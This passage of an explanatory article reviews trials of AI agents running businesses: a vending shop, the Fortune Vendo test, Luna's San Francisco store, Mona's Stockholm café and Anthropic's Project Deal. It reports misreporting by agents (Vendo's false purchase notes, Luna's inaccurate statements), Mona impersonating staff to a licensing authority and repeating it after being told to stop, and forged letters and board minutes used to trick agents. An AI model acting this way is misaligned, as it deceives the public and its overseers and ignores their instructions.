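Menon and colleagues found that drift can spread in roughly this way, even between models from different companies. They let GPT-4o-mini run the simulated fund until it had strayed from the profit goal, then gave its record to other models. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they started from scratch, drifted further from it when given the record. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a simulated emergency room, though, most of the models recovered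 well, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

A supervisor that reads a long record of the shopkeeper's concessions may therefore start to treat concessions as normal, whichever company made the supervisor. The same could have happened when the newsroom switched models. If Sonnet 4.5 received the first version's conversations, its context already included a week of free snacks, and it would deserve some credit for charging again.

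### Fewer guardrails

Graham said the newsroom model had fewer guardrails than the public Claude but did not specify which were missing. Some may have been classifiers, separate programs that screen messages for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training. According to Anthropic's report, the company added no new classifiers against jailbreaks, so the public product may have some that the shop lacked.

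Such screens probably would not have stopped Claudius from giving away crisps, because they mostly look for dangerous material, such as help with making weapons. They might have caught the offers of stun guns. Nobody seems to have run the shop with the public product's protections, so Graham's explanation has the least direct evidence of the five.

The evidence is better on defences meant to make agents follow company policy. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two such defences with their simulated retailer and found that they reduced failures by only 8 to 9 per cent on average. The defences also didn't consistently improve a combined score that rewards an agent for refusing dishonest requests only if it can still serve honest customers.

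Okamoto and colleagues tested a simple guardrail, an extra line in the system prompt telling the assistant to obey all laws regardless of what a user asked. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure, it raised compliance by 76 percentage points in Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 in GLM 4.7 Flash. Without the line, when the prompt described the regulation in neutral terms and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, a claim of an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. Adding the line fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

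The wording of the rule also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt only required certified suppliers, but it complied just 34 per cent of the time once the prompt added the small fine, apparently because it treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. These results don't show how a Claude model would respond to a stricter prompt, but they make it risky to assume that adding a sentence to Claudius's prompt would have kept the newsroom shop in business.

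### What a separate test would need

The newsroom trial can't separate these causes, because they nearly always occurred together. Each of Long's messages about Moscow put more pressure on Claudius to please her, added text to its context window and contained another false claim. The second version changed the model and added a supervisor at the same time, and by then the reporters had had another week of practice. Both versions apparently lacked the public guardrails, so the trial can't show what difference those guardrails would have made.

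Andon Labs could check the companies' explanation without running an experiment. Its logs should record how many tokens were in Claudius's context window when it announced the giveaway, and whether the instructions about profit were still among them. If the window was only a tenth full, the explanation would be doubtful.

Testing the other suspected causes requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time. The reporters can't forget what they learned, so a model would have to play the customers, preferably one that adapts its messages as in *SPINE*. The shop could run with an empty context window or one already full of old conversations, with or without a list of who may change prices, with a supervisor that runs on the same model or a different one, and with or without the public guardrails. Helpfulness is the hardest to vary because Anthropic would have to train a version of the model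 that gets less reward for pleasing people, which outsiders can't do.

Five causes with two settings each make 32 combinations. Running each combination four times would take 128 runs, with each cause present in 64 and absent from 64. That would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the rate of giveaways from 50 to 25 per cent. Detecting smaller effects would take more runs, as would detecting whether one cause matters only when another is present. For example, a full context window might do no harm unless somebody is arguing with the agent.

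## Later trials with real customers

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, or to have repeated the newsroom trial with a newer model. The closest thing to a repeat took place shortly before Fortune magazine's conference for chief operating officers in Arizona in June 2026. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy essential items for the guests. By then Andon Labs' agents were also running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both open to the public.

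### Journalists against an agent again

Vendo refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana, which is legal in Arizona. One editor then had Claude write a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected the letter too, according to Lichtenberg. This looks like progress, since the newsroom agents had accepted forged board minutes about six months earlier.

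The letter may have been an easier test than the forged minutes, though. Petersson said he was relieved, because he would not want it to be that easy to get illegal goods from an AI. If the letter asked for something illegal, Vendo had a good reason to refuse even if it believed the letter, and the first office version of Claudius was already fairly good at refusing requests for drugs and weapons. The forged minutes asked for free snacks. Lichtenberg doesn't report what the letter requested or whether the editor kept arguing afterwards.

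| | Wall Street Journal | Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nearly 70 | About 25 |
| Length | About three weeks | Unreported, but it ended with the conference |
| Task | Sell snacks at a profit | Buy items for conference guests |
| What a successful trick would bring | Free goods for everyone | Odd purchases for the magazine's own event |
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4.5 | Unreported |

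The Journal's reporters did most of their damage by talking down Claudius's prices, which nobody could do to Vendo because it apparently had nothing to sell. Fortune's staff also had a reason to hold back, since a successful prank could have left their guests without supplies. The task and customers were different and the model is unknown, so Vendo's firmness can't be credited to better AI alone.

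Vendo had more trouble with routine work. When dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders and wrote in its notes that it had bought things when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. A false note can do more harm than a false message to a customer, because the agent may rely on the note later.

Somebody at Fortune also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. An agent that refuses such a request from a customer is an improvement on Seymour Cash. It would be a serious fault for Vendo to refuse Andon Labs, but Lichtenberg doesn't report that the company asked.

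### A gift shop with no price tags

By spring 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to its announcement, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In April it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's wealthy Cow Hollow district, and put an agent called Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a debit card, and told it to make a profit.

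Luna hired the painters, designed the logo, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. It also interviewed the staff, though Andon Labs formally employs them. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

Customers have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. In a New York Times report, reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders acknowledged that they left off the price tags on purpose. They are therefore responsible for some of the shop's trouble. When a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy a can of Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought buying the drink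 from the clerk would have been quicker.

Luna seems harder to haggle with than Claudius was. Elliot Lee, a visitor, told a reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* that he tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's margins, and failed at both. But that was one customer on one visit, and Claudius had also been strict at first.

Luna offered Felix Johnson, the store lead, $21 an hour, and he negotiated it up to $24, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted as Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. His two colleagues, both women, got $22. When the New York Times asked about the difference, Luna attributed it to Johnson's greater experience.

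### Candles, rotas and a forecast

Luna made several mistakes that no customer had tricked it into. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it bought far too many scented candles. Within two weeks of the opening, its mistakes with the staff rota had closed the shop for three days.

Its statements about the business were also unreliable. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists lies about what Luna had done in the shop, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote that summary, and "lies" may be too strong a word, as it often was for the office agents. The summary attributes the attempted hire to system errors.

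Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop missed that forecast and still had no profit in mid-August. In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked "the Board" when it got stuck.

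The shop's workers describe a less busy manager. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible when people needed time off. Another worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was the easiest job he had ever had, working under "a damn near non-entity". *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Schäfer's article for the German site ComputerBase, also reports losses and contented staff.

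### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs said that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had fired a person before. For months, Luna had only given warnings and arranged extra training. Its own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to *A real-life Terminator* (2026), an Inc. article reprinted in The Star.

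Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones agreed with Luna while weaker ones hesitated. The wording of the question suggested which answer the company expected, so if the replays included it, they partly measured how well each model picks up on such cues.

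Luna was lenient, as Claudius had been, although the employee needed no forged documents or invented rules. Barmann (2026) adds in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* that the employee once bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview. Petersson conceded that a human manager would have acted much sooner.

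It is unclear which model made these decisions. Stan and the New York Times name Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the Inc. article names Opus 4.8, which came out a month after the shop opened. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna in between, or one of the August reports may be wrong.

### Sixty thousand dollars left

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April. SFGate reported that by September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

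The real loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and one worker at $22 an hour for eight hours a day would have cost about $26,000 more, for a total of $63,500 before stock. Revenue didn't cover the cost of the model, so somebody must be paying the rent, the wages or the model's bills from another account. Johnson told Axios that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years so that Luna could learn without pressure to make a profit. That fits the numbers, though Axios also wrongly calls Andon Labs, a separate company, an arm of Anthropic.

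Luna estimated in April that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes $250 of that and paying one worker takes most of the rest, so the estimate works only if the $500 is what remains after paying suppliers. If goods cost the shop half of what it charges, it would have to sell $1,000 of goods a day, or about 36 of its $28 mugs. When IEEE Spectrum interviewed the clerk an hour into his shift, two people had come in and neither had bought anything.

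Many human owners lose money on a new boutique on an expensive street, and customers at this one have to phone for a price. Without a similar shop run by a human to compare it with, nobody can tell how much of the loss is Luna's fault. But Luna chose the stock, which both SFGate's reporter and the worker who spoke to Pirate Wires blamed for the poor sales.

### Six thousand napkins in Stockholm

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in The Star as *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). It bought too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the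 menu.

In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on these orders and on the baristas' "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest of them.

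Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, which explains the duplicate orders better than it explains the eggs. To avoid buying the eggs, Mona needed to know what equipment the café had and to consider it when ordering.

Mona also emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that someone told Mona to stop, but it then did the same thing under another colleague's name. This was more serious than ordering too many napkins, because Mona deliberately misled a public authority. The instruction to stop may have dropped out of its context window, or Mona may have thought the instruction covered only the first colleague's name.

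Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. But Andon Labs employs the baristas and guarantees their pay, so the company may deserve most of the credit.

By May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales, and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper that carried the same agency's reporting. Most of the money spent had gone on one-off setup costs. Sales averaged roughly $200 a day, a modest start for a new café and not the boom in the PYMNTS headline.

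Business seems to have got worse since. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. Ten sales would have to average $20 each to match the café's daily revenue in the spring. Curiosity probably brought in many of the early visitors.

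### Agents that traded for Anthropic's staff

Agents did much better in a market where nobody was trying to cheat them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week of trading among 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025, around the time the newsroom shop closed. Each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for that person's agent. The agents then advertised and haggled in Slack without consulting anyone.

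The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the actual goods. People rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one of them. Forty-six per cent said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another agent, which had permission to buy itself a present, chose 19 ping-pong balls.

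Anthropic secretly ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two of the runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

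According to Anthropic, people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so we can't tell from these rankings whether people noticed. The fairness ratings are better evidence, averaging 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's.

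The market would not have exposed Claudius's main weakness, selling too cheaply. If an agent underpriced its owner's bike, the sale still counted as a deal and a colleague got a bargain. Each agent also had only one person's belongings to lose. Claudius's other familiar weakness, inventing a human life for itself, did appear. While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, an agent wrote that it had been busy moving into its new place and now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation".

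### Whether people could do better

When Petersson said he didn't "actually think humans can do much better," he was talking about the vending machine in Anthropic's office after a year of operation. He didn't extend the claim to shops and cafés. He told the Fortune audience that agents do better at simpler operations, and his own company's results support this.

The claim could be true simply because one fridge can't earn much. Suppose it makes $150 a week before anyone is paid to manage it. Paying a person $25 an hour for five hours a week would use up $125 of that. An agent could choose worse snacks than that person and still leave the owner with more money, provided the model was cheap and nobody had to keep fixing its mistakes. That would be a good reason to use an agent, but Petersson's words sound like a claim about skill rather than cost.

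No published figures support either claim. The simulations don't settle the matter either, because they include only one human run and an estimate of what a strong strategy could earn. To settle it for the real machine, Andon Labs would need to publish its sales, the cost of its goods, the cost of running the model, and the hours that people spent helping. It could then have a person run the same machine for a few months, answering customers in Slack under the agent's name so that customers behaved the same way. Andon Labs has leased a shop for three years, so it could afford this experiment.

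Petersson also has a commercial interest in the answer. Andon Labs earns its money by testing what AI companies' models can do in real-world work, and on its Y Combinator page it calls the safety of keeping humans in the loop "a mirage". The founders said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they don't want a worldwide chain of AI-run shops, but in September 2026 they opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself. Andon Market was losing money at the time, and two months later Tuutti found that the café still wasn't making a profit.

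His admissions, including that Luna was slower to act than a human boss, deserve more weight than his praise because they could drive customers away. His guess that AI could manage a company like Walmart in two years has much less support, because his own agent has struggled to schedule three shop assistants.

### Paid freelance work

Agents have made clearer progress on jobs that start with a written brief and end with a finished piece of work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real projects that freelancers were paid to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5 per cent for the best agent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, about twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing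 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These projects don't require an agent to keep track of stock for five months or to refuse clients who ask for free work.
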